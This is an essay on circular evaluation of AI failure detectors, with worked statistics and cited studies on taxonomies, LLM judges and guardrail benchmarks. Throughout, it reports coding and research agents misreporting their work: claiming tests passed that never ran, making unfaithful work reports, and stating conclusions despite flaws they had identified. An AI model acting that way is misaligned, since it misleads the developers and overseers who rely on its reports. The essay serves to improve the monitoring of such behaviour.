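# Circularity when a failure category and its detector are built from the same examples

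## How one set of cases produces both a category and its detector

Companies that run AI systems keep large archives of transcripts, which record what a user asked, what the model wrote and which tools it used. To learn how often a model misbehaves in a particular way, a safety team names the behaviour and writes a definition of it, which makes it a failure category. The team then builds a detector, which is any method for deciding whether a transcript belongs to the category. It can be a keyword rule, a trained classifier, or a language model prompted with a description of what to look for.

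An evaluation is circular when a team uses the same few transcripts to define a failure category, build a detector for it and test that detector. The team then measures how well the detector identifies the cases it was built from, but may report the result as a measure of how well it identifies the failure in general. Psychologists who build questionnaires and doctors who evaluate diagnostic tests encountered this problem well before AI safety teams did.

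### An invented example

In an invented example, a company runs a coding agent, a language model that edits files and executes commands for a developer. Someone on the safety team notices a transcript in which the agent reports that all tests passed, although the command log contains no test run. The team searches user complaints and finds 11 more like it. They call the category "reports tests it never ran" and write a one-sentence definition. They put the definition into a prompt for a language model, add three of the 12 transcripts as examples, and edit the wording until the model flags all 12. They then tell management that the detector found 12 out of 12 cases.

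Every step is reasonable, and the summary is true. But a manager will probably take it to mean that the detector would catch nearly all such transcripts among the next hundred thousand. The 12 transcripts give almost no support for that because they are the founding cases, the examples the team used first to define the category and then to build the detector.

### The usual pipeline

The team followed a short version of a standard procedure from qualitative social science. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) sets out a fuller version as practical guidance. A person reads about 100 transcripts in full and takes free-form notes on what went wrong, which social scientists call open coding. Jarmak advises noting the first failure that mattered and leaving out its later symptoms. An agent that plans to edit the wrong module will then test the wrong thing and misread the result,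 and counting each of these errors would give long runs too much weight. The sample should also include apparent successes, because a reader who looks only at known failures will miss the same kinds of failure as the method that found them.

The reader then groups the notes into five to ten themes, which become a taxonomy, a set of failure categories meant to be used together. The team writes a codebook that gives annotators a definition, examples and counterexamples for each category. Two or more people use the codebook to label the same transcripts, then compare results and revise the definitions where they disagree.

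Next, researchers turn the codebook into a detector, sometimes by copying it almost directly. In *CocoaBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, a language model acts as the judge that assigns the labels. Its prompt contains the same definitions as the taxonomy, along with an instruction to include a category whenever a failure even partially matches. The judge used the "other" option in fewer than 0.5% of the runs it classified. That could mean that the taxonomy is nearly complete, or only that the judge followed the instruction to accept partial matches.

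Finally, the team compares the detector's labels with human labels on a sample and, if the agreement looks good enough, runs the detector over the whole archive.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) calls defining a taxonomy and handing it to a judge model "a now-common move", and recent work on agents supports this. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model searched 20,574 real coding sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes where a developer objected to something the agent had done. Two researchers open-coded a random 100 of these episodes and revised the resulting codebook over three rounds. A judge model then labelled all 16,118. One of its categories, "inaccurate self-reporting", covers the invented team's failure and applied to 22.58% of episodes. On a random 100 episodes with expert labels, the judge's accuracy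 averaged 0.82 over six kinds of label. The paper does not state whether the researchers kept the development episodes out of this test, but this hardly matters because two random draws of 100 from 16,118 would share less than one episode on average.

The overlap is much larger in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which examined agents that carry out whole research projects. Three experts labelled 50 runs and revised the taxonomy over five rounds, until they agreed closely. The researchers then tested their judge on the same 50 runs, and it found 80.7% of the failures the experts had marked. The judge went on to label all 800 runs in the collection. Its most frequent finding, in 82.5% of runs, was "uncorrected self-awareness", in which the agent identifies a serious flaw in its own work and reports the conclusion anyway. Some of that 82.5% may come from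 the judge's instructions, which set a quota. An automated checker normally sent back any analysis with fewer than 28 numbered issues, or with fewer than three about the agent's review of its own work.

Language models can also help create the categories. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between agents, a judge model proposed names for the patterns in the corpus, human reviewers merged the names into a short list, and a judge model then labelled all 720 games. Some teams rely less on their own cases. In *UniACE* (2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues combined categories from earlier benchmarks with patterns they saw in their own transcripts, so at least part of their taxonomy came from elsewhere.

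### What 12 out of 12 measures

Judging a detector requires a reference standard, the procedure whose verdict counts as the correct answer. For the invented team this could be an annotator who reads each command log and decides whether the tests ran. Suppose that the team draws 400 new transcripts at random, and that the annotator labels all of them without seeing what the detector made of them. The (invented) results look like this:

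| | Annotator: real failure | Annotator: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 26 | 18 | 44 |
| Detector does not flag it | 14 | 342 | 356 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of real failures that the detector flags, here 26 of 40, or 65%. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are real failures, 26 of 44, or 59%. Specificity is the share of harmless transcripts that the detector does not flag, 342 of 360, or 95%. Precision also depends on how common the failure is. If the failure were ten times rarer, with the same recall and specificity, precision would fall to about 12%.

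The founding cases fill only the left-hand column, with 12 in the upper cell and 0 in the lower. They include no harmless transcripts, so they can't be used to estimate the detector's specificity or its precision in use. A detector that flagged every transcript in the archive would also score 12 out of 12.

The detector might miss 14 failures in the new sample because the agent worded its claims differently there. Perhaps the agent used the word "tests" in all 12 founding cases, because the team had searched the complaints for that word. In the new transcripts, the agent sometimes writes that it has "verified the change", which misleads the developer just as much, but a prompt built around the 12 cases doesn't catch it.

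That possibility is a reason to distinguish the detector from the construct, the underlying property that the category is meant to capture. Here the construct is something like misleading a developer about whether the code has passed its tests. The written definition is one attempt to define that property, the detector is an attempt to apply the definition, and either attempt can fail even if the other succeeds.

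Beesetty studied a category called "compositional collapse", in which a model solving a mathematics problem notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. Beesetty measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. A judge model and native speakers of 11 languages agreed at 0.93 on whether answers were correct, but at only 0.09 on which failures were collapses. Two sets of human readers agreed with each other at 0.66, so people could recognise the category. When Beesetty gave the same judge model the instructions that the humans had received, its agreement with the second set of readers rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Most of the fault therefore lay in the detector's prompt rather than in the category.

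The reference standard can also be disputed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, built a detector for a broader version of the invented team's category. In one of their test cases, the agent claimed that an installation command had created a file. In the log, the file was absent beforehand and the command succeeded. The human annotators accepted the claim because creating the file was a normal effect of the command, while the detector flagged it because nothing later confirmed that the file existed. The flag counted as a false alarm, though it would have been correct under a stricter reference standard.

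### Four routes to the reported number

The founding cases can reach a reported recall figure in four ways.

1. The team fits the detector to them. In the example the team edited the prompt until it flagged all 12, so 12 out of 12 was the condition for stopping work. No other result could have appeared in the summary.

2. The team adjusts the definition to them. Suppose that two reviewers disagree about a founding case in which the agent ran half the tests and reported that all had passed. They settle the matter by restricting the category to runs with no tests at all. Their agreement improves, and the detector no longer has to deal with a hard case. Fei and colleagues' five rounds of revision leave room for this, as does the similar procedure behind MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems.

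3. The correct answers depend on the detector. Annotators may see its verdict before they give their own, or they may apply the rule in its prompt. If the annotator of the 400 transcripts adopted the prompt's narrow reading and relabelled 8 of the 14 misses as harmless, recall would rise from 65% to 81% with no change to the detector. Fei and colleagues gave their judge a rule against crediting an agent for naming a flaw that it then leaves in place. They describe this rule as the working definition of "uncorrected self-awareness", and their experts labelled runs under the same rubric as the judge. Agreement on that pattern may partly reflect the shared rule.

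4. The detector, or whatever first turned up the founding cases, selects the test cases. If the team checks only the 44 flagged transcripts, it confirms 26 failures, all of which the detector found, and recall appears to be 100%. The precision of 59% is still sound, but nobody reads the 14 misses. The source of the category can have a similar effect. Tang and colleagues count an episode only when a developer objects, so a false test report that the developer believed appears neither in their categories nor in their test sample.

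These routes need different remedies. For example, new transcripts would address the fitted prompt but not an annotator who applies the detector's own rule.

### Forming a hypothesis and testing it

Starting from bad transcripts is still reasonable. It is hard to see how anyone would define "reports tests it never ran" without having seen an instance, and for a rare failure 12 cases may be all that exist. Those cases also prove that the agent did this at least 12 times. Rerunning the detector on them is useful as a regression test, since a later version that missed several of them would clearly have a fault.

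The mistake is to count the 12 cases again as evidence of how well the detector works. A result is evidence that the detector is good only if a good detector is more likely to produce it than a bad one. The team kept editing until the detector flagged all 12, so a detector that had learned the word "tests" would have scored 12 out of 12, just like one that had learned the construct.

Jarmak makes a similar distinction. The first reading produces a vocabulary and a small labelled collection, but estimating how often each failure occurs requires a separate sample. A judge model needs to be validated on expert-labelled cases that were not used in development, and if a category's definition later changes, the agreement figure for that category is no longer valid. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026), where language models do all the coding, recommends treating the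 resulting categories as hypotheses for human review. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) held back a set of behaviour descriptions to measure agreement between human and model coders. It also checked whether those descriptions required any new codes, which tests the codebook as well as the model that applies it.

Yang and colleagues separated development cases from test cases for a failure close to the invented one. They began with 1,221 annotations from Tang and colleagues' "inaccurate self-reporting" category and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They built a taxonomy from 339 such claims and used it to guide their detector. For the test, they randomly drew 500 other sessions, excluding development material and related sessions, and annotated 435 work reports from them. They gave the detector each report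 and the work before it, but none of the later challenges or admissions. It reached 87% recall and 91% precision over 2,356 claims. The same underlying model reached 60% recall and 79% precision when asked simply whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

Unlike the 12 out of 12 result, these figures describe performance on new cases. But Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, and a fresh sample cannot rule that out.

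## Recall measured on the cases that shaped the detector

The invented team's 12 out of 12 is an apparent recall, meaning recall measured on cases that helped to build the detector. On new transcripts the same detector caught 26 of 40 failures. Statisticians call the difference optimism:

optimism = apparent recall − recall expected on new cases

For the invented team, the optimism is 100% − 65%, or 35 percentage points. The 65% is uncertain because the new sample contained only 40 failures. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 78%, so the optimism could plausibly be anything from 22 to 50 points.

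A team can overestimate a detector's recall without ever writing a rule for a particular transcript, simply by trying several detectors and keeping the one that scores best. A score on a few cases depends partly on how good the detector is and partly on how well it happens to suit those cases. Picking the top scorer therefore favours detectors that were lucky, and the luck does not carry over to new transcripts.

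### The best of 40 mediocre rules

Suppose the team writes 40 candidate rules for "reports tests it never ran". Each has a true recall of 50%, and the rules catch transcripts independently of one another. The team tries all 40 on the 12 founding cases and keeps the one that catches the most.

A single rule catches 6 of the 12 on average, but its score varies like the number of heads in 12 tosses of a coin. Let F(k) be the probability that one rule catches at most k cases. The best rule catches at most k only if all 40 rules do, which has probability F(k)^40. The average of a score equals the sum of the probabilities that it exceeds 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the best rule's average score is

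12 − [F(0)^40 + F(1)^40 + … + F(11)^40]

Nearly all of the sum in brackets comes from its last four terms. F(8) is 0.927, so the term for 8 is its 40th power, 0.048. The terms for 9, 10 and 11 are 0.459, 0.881 and 0.990. The four terms add up to 2.38, and subtracting that from 12 gives an average of about 9.6 cases out of 12. The team would typically report a recall of about 80% for a rule that will catch half of all new failures.

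The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives:

| Rules tried | Average score of the best, out of 12 | Apparent recall | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 50% | 0 points |
| 5 | 8.0 | 67% | 17 points |
| 10 | 8.6 | 72% | 22 points |
| 40 | 9.6 | 80% | 30 points |
| 200 | 10.5 | 87% | 37 points |

Most of the damage comes early. Five attempts, which is a quiet afternoon of prompt editing, already add 17 points.

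A rule with a true recall of 80%, picked in advance, would also catch 9.6 of 12 on average, so the team can't tell from the winning score which situation it is in. Picking the top scorer also doesn't reliably find a good rule when there is one. If one of the 40 rules had a true recall of 80% and the other 39 had 50%, the good rule would win outright about 40% of the time and tie for first about 25% of the time. Otherwise, at least one of the mediocre rules would score higher.

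Using more cases reduces the optimism. With 120 founding cases instead of 12, the best of the 40 mediocre rules would have an apparent recall of about 60%, which is 10 points too high rather than 30.

Correlation between the candidates also helps. Forty versions of one prompt will probably catch and miss many of the same transcripts, and where they all succeed or fail together there is nothing to choose between. A rough formula, which treats the scores as normally distributed and equally correlated, is

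optimism ≈ 2.16 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − ρ)

Here p is the true recall, n is the number of cases and ρ is the correlation between any two candidates' scores. The 2.16 is the average maximum of 40 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With independent candidates the formula gives an optimism of 31 points, close to the exact answer. A correlation of 0.75 halves the optimism, and it disappears if all 40 candidates are effectively the same rule.

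This is not very reassuring, because the 40 rules were written without reference to the cases. The best of them would catch all 12 only about 1% of the time, but a person who edits a prompt after reading the cases it missed can reach 12 out of 12 almost every time.

### A test assembled from lucky items

Edward Cureton, who worked on the statistics of mental tests, addressed this problem in a short 1950 paper, "Validity, Reliability, and Baloney". Test designers commonly wrote more questions than they needed, gave them to people whose grades or other outcomes they already knew, and kept the questions whose answers tracked the outcome. Cureton objected to then using the same people to show how well the finished test predicted that outcome. He demonstrated that a meaningless test could look valid on the sample used to choose its questions. According to *Voodoo and circularity errors* (Vul and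 Pashler, 2012), he called the resulting estimates of predictive power "baloney".

Cureton's version is in one respect worse than the best-of-40 example, because the designer keeps many items that each agree slightly with the right answers by chance, and adds them up. In the total score, the rest of each item's variation tends to cancel out as noise while the chance agreement accumulates, so the test can look better than any single item in it. A detector prompt with 20 phrases, each kept because it helped with some founding case, is more like Cureton's test than like a single best rule.

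Pashler came across the paper after he and three colleagues had found the same mistake in brain imaging. Researchers would search all the voxels, the thousands of small volumes into which a scanner divides the brain, for those whose activity correlated with a personality measure, and then report the correlation in those voxels. "Just swap voxels for items, and it's the same problem," Pashler wrote in a message that Gelman (2009) quoted in *A longstanding principle in statistics*.

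The brain-imaging critique *High Correlations in fMRI Studies* (Vul, 2009) simulated 1,000 experiments using unrelated random numbers, each with 10 subjects, 10,000 voxels and one behavioural measure. The analysis kept the voxels whose positive correlation with behaviour was significant at p < 0.01. With 10 subjects, that requires a correlation above roughly 0.7, which 50 to 100 of the 10,000 voxels will exceed by chance. The average activity of the selected voxels then correlated very highly with behaviour, and the scatter plots looked convincing.

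In another example from Vul, temperatures at a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, correlated at −0.87 with the daily movements of a set of stocks. The set was found by comparing 10 days of temperature readings with 3,315 financial instruments on the New York Stock Exchange and averaging the ones that matched best.

Of the 53 brain-imaging articles whose authors answered the survey, 28 had used an analysis of this kind. Readers could not correct the published correlations because the size of the error depended on things they could not see, such as the number of voxels and the amount of noise. Similarly, to remove the optimism from a detector's apparent recall, a manager would need to know how many wordings the team tried, how similar they were, and how much each edit was a response to a particular miss. Few teams keep such a record, and readers cannot reconstruct one for Fei and colleagues'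 80.7%, which was measured on the 50 runs that also shaped their taxonomy.

A stricter acceptance threshold does not solve this. Vul and Pashler point out that it lets through fewer false findings but exaggerates the strength of whatever passes. If the invented team considers only rules that catch at least 10 of the 12 cases, a rule with a true recall of 50% has only a 2% chance of qualifying. But every rule that qualifies will show a recall of at least 83% on those cases, whatever its true recall.

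Selection can also create a false difference between two groups. Vul describes a study in which activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had picked the region because of its correlation in men, so only the men's figure was inflated. A safety team runs the same risk when it compares its detector with an off-the-shelf one on the founding cases, because only the team's detector has been fitted to them.

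### Cross-validation after the choice is made

The usual remedy for a small sample is cross-validation. The analyst splits the cases into parts, builds the detector on all parts but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been left out once. Each case is then tested on a detector built without it.

Cross-validation works only if the analyst repeats every step that used the cases in each round, without the cases left out. Ambroise and McLachlan explained the failure in 2002 for studies that classify tumours by the activity of thousands of genes, measured in a small number of patients. Researchers first used all the patients to pick the genes that best separated the classes, and only then split the patients for cross-validation, so the patients left out in each round had already helped to choose the genes.

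An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A team has 20 transcripts, 10 with the failure and 10 without, and a list of 5,000 phrases. Each phrase has a one-half probability of appearing in any given transcript, whether or not the transcript contains the failure, so every phrase is useless as a detector. If the team picks the phrase whose presence best matches the failures, it will correctly classify 17.7 of the 20 transcripts on average.

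The team then cross-validates, leaving out one transcript at a time. In each round it trains a classifier on the other 19, using the phrase it has already picked. The classifier always learns to flag transcripts that contain the phrase, and it classifies about 89% of the left-out transcripts correctly. If the team had instead searched the 5,000 phrases again in each round, using only the 19 remaining transcripts, accuracy would have averaged 50%, the same as guessing.

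The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on a mock pattern analysis in brain imaging that found a significant result in purely random data because the analysts used the data twice. In genetics, Vul and Pashler cite a 2005 study of real patients by Michiels and colleagues, which found that gene signatures for predicting cancer outcomes were highly unstable and often classified new patients no better than chance.

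### Prompt wording, few-shot examples and cutoffs

A team that builds a detector by prompting a language model makes choices similar to gene selection, and some of these choices are riskier than others.

The prompt's wording is the hardest part to cross-validate. Suppose the invented team finishes its prompt and then divides the 12 founding cases into four groups of three. Holding out a group changes nothing, because the prompt already reflects all 12 cases. A proper version would need a new prompt in each round, written by someone who had read only the other nine cases. The original author can't do this because they have already read all 12. An automatic prompt optimiser can, as long as it starts from the same point each round and its instructions contain no hints from the full set.

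The invented team's prompt includes three of the 12 cases as few-shot examples, which are sample cases shown to the model. Flagging a transcript that is already in the prompt is little evidence that the model can detect the failure elsewhere. Excluding those three leaves 9 out of 9, but these nine aren't independent test cases either, because the team edited the prompt's wording with them in view. The team may also have swapped examples in and out until the model flagged all the remaining cases, and there are 220 ways to choose 3 cases from 12.

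Score cutoffs are the mildest of the three. Some detectors give each transcript a score, and the team decides how high a score must be to count as a flag. If the team sets the cutoff at the lowest score among the 12 founding cases, apparent recall is 100% by construction. If a new failure comes from the same source and no scores are tied, each of the 13 cases is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new one falls below the cutoff with probability 1/13. Expected recall on new cases is therefore 12/13, or 92%, and the optimism in apparent recall is 8 points.

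That is an average. About one time in 20, a cutoff set this way would have a true recall below 78%. The calculation also assumes that the team fixed the scoring method before looking at the 12 cases and that new failures resemble those cases. Neither assumption holds for the invented team. A low cutoff may also flag many harmless transcripts, and the founding cases cannot show whether it does.

### Criteria revised until they met a target

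Doctors make the same kind of choice when they write diagnostic criteria, and when the disease is rare, they have few patients to set aside for testing the criteria. Fatal familial insomnia is an inherited disease in which a misfolded protein destroys parts of the brain, causing severe sleep loss and other symptoms. A genetic test settles the diagnosis, but most neurologists have seen few cases or none and may not think to order it. Chu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Proposal of new diagnostic criteria for fatal familial insomnia*, set out to improve a symptom checklist that their institution had published in 2018.

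The researchers gathered 128 genetically confirmed patients, mostly from published case reports, and 281 controls with other diseases of the same family. They first tried the 2018 criteria on these patients. Then they compared how often each candidate symptom or test result occurred in patients and controls, kept the ones that separated the groups, and added findings that would count against the diagnosis. They settled on a final set when it reached a positive likelihood ratio above 10 and a negative likelihood ratio below 0.1. This means that patients were more than 10 times as likely as controls to meet the criteria, and less than a tenth as likely to fail them.

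The criteria come in a looser grade, "possible", and a stricter one, "probable":

| | Possible, 2018 | Possible, new | Probable, 2018 | Probable, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | 90.6% | 92.2% | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| Specificity | 83.3% | 96.1% | 92.9% | 98.2% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 5.43 | 23.64 | 11.77 | 50.33 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.095 |

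Chu and colleagues call the last step validation, but it appears to have used the same patients as the item selection. They describe only one group, of 128 patients and 281 controls, and the symptom frequencies used to choose the items come from that group. The results also match those counts, since 92.2% is 118 of 128 patients and 96.1% is 270 of 281 controls.

The targets therefore worked like the invented team's decision to stop editing at 12 out of 12. The new "probable" criteria caught 116 of the 128 patients. Had they caught 115, with specificity unchanged, the negative likelihood ratio would have been 0.103 and the criteria would have missed the target. Because the criteria were revised to meet the target and met it by only one patient, the result gives little assurance that they would meet it on other patients.

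The new criteria may still be good. For the "possible" grade, the number of controls correctly excluded rose from 234 to 270, which is probably too large a gain to come from choosing among a few dozen items. Some of the items also distinguish patients from controls very well. Agrypnia excitata, a state of severe sleeplessness with constant movement and an overactive nervous system, occurred in 87 of the patients and only 4 of the controls. But the gain in recall for the same grade was only two patients, and selection could easily account for that.

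### Test cases that leak into training

So far every case in the test had also shaped the detector. Often only some of them have, perhaps because two people drew from the same archive. Let s be the share of the test failures that the detector has already seen, and R its recall on new ones. If it flags everything it has seen, then

apparent recall = s + (1 − s) × R

and the optimism is s × (1 − R). For a detector with a true recall of 65%, an overlap of 20% would raise the reported figure to 72%.

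In *Chasing Shadows*, a paper for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, Evertz, Risse and colleagues measured this effect by deliberately leaking test data into training. They used CodeT5+, a language model for program code, and three public datasets for training models to detect security flaws. For each dataset, they fine-tuned one model without leakage, using 60% of the data for training and a separate 20% for testing. They then trained five more models with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the test cases added to the training data.

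In experiments by Evertz and colleagues, leaking 20% of the test set into the training data raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11, where F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The score kept rising almost linearly as the leak grew, which is expected if the model memorises the leaked cases and does no better on the rest. The researchers present these figures to illustrate a mechanism, not as effect sizes that apply elsewhere. Their models trained for 10 epochs, so they had many chances to memorise each leaked case. A prompt with three examples gives a model less to memorise, although its author may have fitted the wording to those examples just as closely.

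Leakage can also occur without the team causing it, because the language model behind a detector may already have been trained on the test cases if somebody had posted them online. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 security papers from 2023 and 2024 and found leakage in all or part of 20 of them. They judged it likely in another 27, for instance where a test set had been public before the model's training cutoff.

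They tested seven real models for leakage by giving them the first half of each of 100 messages describing code changes and 100 functions, all from one of the three datasets. No model completed any of them correctly. They take this as strong evidence against leakage in that case, but acknowledge that they can't rule it out. Recitation is a demanding test, though, and a model may have learned something useful from an example that it can't repeat.

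### Guardrail models on public and new prompts

Public benchmarks raise the same worry about guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen requests to a chatbot and block harmful ones. Developers may have trained a guardrail on the same prompts that others use to test it, or on similar ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested 10 guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that he wrote for the study.

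Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified the largest share of prompts correctly overall, but its accuracy fell 57 points, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, at 6.5 points. Young suggests that the guardrails' training data included public test prompts.

Part of any such gap could come from the different shares of harmless prompts in the two sets. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. (The paper's counts disagree by 100 prompts, but more than a third of the public set is harmless either way.) A guardrail that never blocked anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a 31-point gap without any overfitting.

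This explains little for Qwen3Guard. It misclassified about 117 of the public prompts. Even if all of these were harmful, it caught about 683 of the 800 harmful public prompts, a recall of 85%. It classified 49 prompts in the new set correctly, so it caught at most 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 36%. Its recall therefore fell by at least 49 percentage points.

It is much less clear how much of that fall comes from optimistic benchmark scores, because the new prompts were also harder. Young wrote many of them to look like legitimate research or business requests, and he expected guardrails to do worse on sophisticated attacks than on blunt ones. A guardrail with no exposure to public benchmarks might well show a large drop too.

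Granite Guardian's small gap is within the 8.2-point margin of error that Young gives for the new set, so the true gap could be zero. A small gap also doesn't prove quality, since a guardrail that was wrong half the time on both sets would have no gap. But the contrast between the two models suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the larger gap, unless Granite Guardian's original score was so low that it had little room to fall.

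A cleaner experiment would train the same guardrail twice, once with a collection of prompts and once without it, and test both versions on that collection so that the prompts are equally hard for both. Some tests of detectors for reward hacking, where an agent games the measure of its success, already hold out whole sources of data for a similar reason.

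## Definitions revised until annotators agree

Annotators revising a codebook usually stop once they agree often enough. By then they have fitted the definition to the transcripts, much as the invented team fitted its prompt to the 12 founding cases.

High agreement after the revisions shows that these annotators can apply the definition consistently to similar cases. But they could agree just as well on a definition that leaves out half of the failures, or on one that outsiders would read differently.

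### What kappa measures

The formula for Cohen's kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items two annotators agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance. If one annotator says yes to a share a of the items and the other says yes to a share b, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Suppose two reviewers label 100 transcripts for "reports tests it never ran". Both say yes to 20 and both say no to 60. Each also says yes to 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80% of the transcripts. Since each says yes to 30%, chance agreement is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52, which most teams would consider too low.

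In all 20 disputed transcripts, the agent ran some of the tests and reported that every test had passed. The reviewers restrict the category to transcripts where the agent ran no tests, then label again. Both now say yes to the same 20 undisputed transcripts and no to the other 80, so kappa is 1. Kappa would also have been 1 if they had widened the category to include partial test runs, because both would have said yes to the same 40.

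So two definitions can have the same perfect score even though one covers twice as many transcripts. If partial runs do mislead developers, the narrow definition misses half of the failures the team cares about. A detector that catches 18 of the 20 narrow cases and none of the partial runs would have a reported recall of 90% but would catch only 45% of those failures. Narrowing the definition is probably more tempting, because anyone can recognise a log with no test run, while a partial run requires a judgement about how much testing is enough.

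Relabelling the same transcripts also exaggerates how well the reviewers will agree on new ones. Suppose the 20 disagreements were of many different kinds, eight of which came up only once, and the reviewers wrote a rule for each kind. Under the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next transcript raises a new kind of disagreement is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of transcripts, here 8/100. Even if every new rule works perfectly, the reviewers should expect to disagree on about 8% of new transcripts. If each reviewer still labels 30% of transcripts yes, kappa would be about 0.81 on new transcripts, compared with 1 on the relabelled ones.

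Kappa also depends on how common the failure is. Two annotators who agree on 94% of transcripts have a kappa of 0.88 if each flags half of them, 0.78 if each flags 16%, and only 0.22 if each flags 4%. The low figure is fair, because in that case both annotators flag the same 1% of transcripts and disagree about another 6%. Kappa measured on a sample rich in failures, such as a collection of user complaints, may therefore be much higher than the same annotators would reach on the archive.

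Kappa does not fall when both annotators make the same mistake. If the codebook tells them to read only the agent's final report, neither will open the command log, and they may agree perfectly that a report of passing tests is honest.

### The figures for MAST

MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, is a good case for the formula because its developers measured agreement both among people and between people and a judge model. A multi-agent system divides a task among several language-model agents, which might act as programmer, tester and manager. The developers studied about 150 traces, or logs of complete runs, from five such systems and identified 14 failure modes. Five concern the specification, such as repeating steps or not knowing when to stop. Six concern interactions between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent's input. Three concern checking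 the result.

Annotators tested and revised the definitions over three rounds, each with five traces from the same pool, and reached a kappa of 0.88. The developers then gave the taxonomy to a judge model and compared its labels with human ones. With few-shot examples in its prompt, the judge had an accuracy of 0.94 and a kappa of 0.77.

Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement behind these two figures:

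p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.94 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.74

Chance agreement is this high because most failure modes are absent from most traces. The judge's recall was also 0.77, and its accuracy, kappa and recall together imply that people marked a failure in about 16% of the decisions. In 1,000 decisions, the judge would find about 124 of 161 failures, miss 37 and raise 23 false alarms. A judge that never reported a failure would have an accuracy of about 84%, with a kappa and recall of 0. The actual judge's 94% accuracy is only about 10 points higher, so a safety team would learn more from its recall.

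Recall was 0.62 without the few-shot examples and 0.77 with them. How much of this gain would carry over to new traces depends on whether the examples came from the test set. Under the earlier formula for leaked test cases, if the developers tested the judge on 19 traces and put three of them in its prompt, recognising those three would raise recall from 0.62 to about 0.68. The prompt would have to contain about 40% of the failures in the test set for recognition to explain the whole gain. Overlap could therefore explain part of the gain, but probably not all of it.

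The public file of human labels covers 19 traces, which three annotators labelled in four rounds. Each round used a different revision of the taxonomy, with 18, 17, 17 and then 14 failure modes, and the codes are not comparable between rounds. Three rounds of five traces would account for 15 of the 19. If the file lists the rounds in order, the annotators reached an agreement of 0.88 with lists of 17 or 18 modes, and all three applied the published list of 14 to only four traces.

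Kappa is unstable in rounds this small. With five traces and 17 modes, each annotator makes 85 yes-or-no decisions. If chance agreement was again about 0.74, a kappa of 0.88 corresponds to two or three disagreements between a pair of annotators, and one more disagreement would lower kappa by about 0.05.

The 0.88 is also not independent of the founding traces, since the annotators drew every round from the pool that had produced the categories. In a more independent check, the developers applied the taxonomy to two systems that had not been used to create it, and human annotators agreed at 0.79. This is the best evidence that the definitions work beyond their original cases. The drop from 0.88 is too small to mean much. If the four remaining traces in the file come from the new systems, the drop amounts to little more than one extra disagreement.

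The agreement score of 0.79 measures whether people can apply the 14 definitions to new systems, but the definitions may still omit failures that are common in those systems. Annotators have 14 codes and no way to record a failure that fits none of them. If two annotators both noticed such a failure, both would enter 14 zeros for it, and the calculation would count 14 agreements. If the annotators were on the team that wrote the definitions, the score also doesn't show how outsiders would interpret them.

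A single kappa for a whole taxonomy can also hide a lack of agreement within its categories. Suppose one category occurs in 90% of traces and another in 10%, and two annotators assign labels at random to match these rates, without reading any traces. They will agree on 82% of decisions in each category, and kappa within each category is 0. But if an analyst pools all the decisions into one table, the overall share of yes answers is 50%, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is 0.64, which looks like fairly good agreement. Reporting kappa separately for each category avoids this. It also reveals cases like Beesetty's "compositional collapse", where agreement on one category was poor although agreement on correctness was excellent.

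The judge model later labeled a public collection of 1,642 traces. Anyone who counts failures in that collection is counting the judge's labels, and would need the judge's recall for each failure mode to know which counts are too low.

### Criteria that change during grading

A team can't avoid all this by fixing its definition before anyone reads a transcript. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people work out what they are looking for partly by grading examples. The paper introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a language model's output. EvalGen suggests criteria, such as a length limit or a certain tone, which the developer can edit or add to. For each criterion, it generates several candidate checks, written as code or as prompts for a judge model. The developer meanwhile grades outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen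 selects the checks that best match those grades.

Nine practitioners who used language models in their work tried the tool on a task adapted from a real application. They needed criteria to grade outputs, and grading led them to change those criteria. Even participants who graded some outputs before writing any criteria kept refining their criteria as they graded more, and went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift". They concluded that people cannot completely settle evaluation criteria before judging outputs, and that some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a participant had seen.

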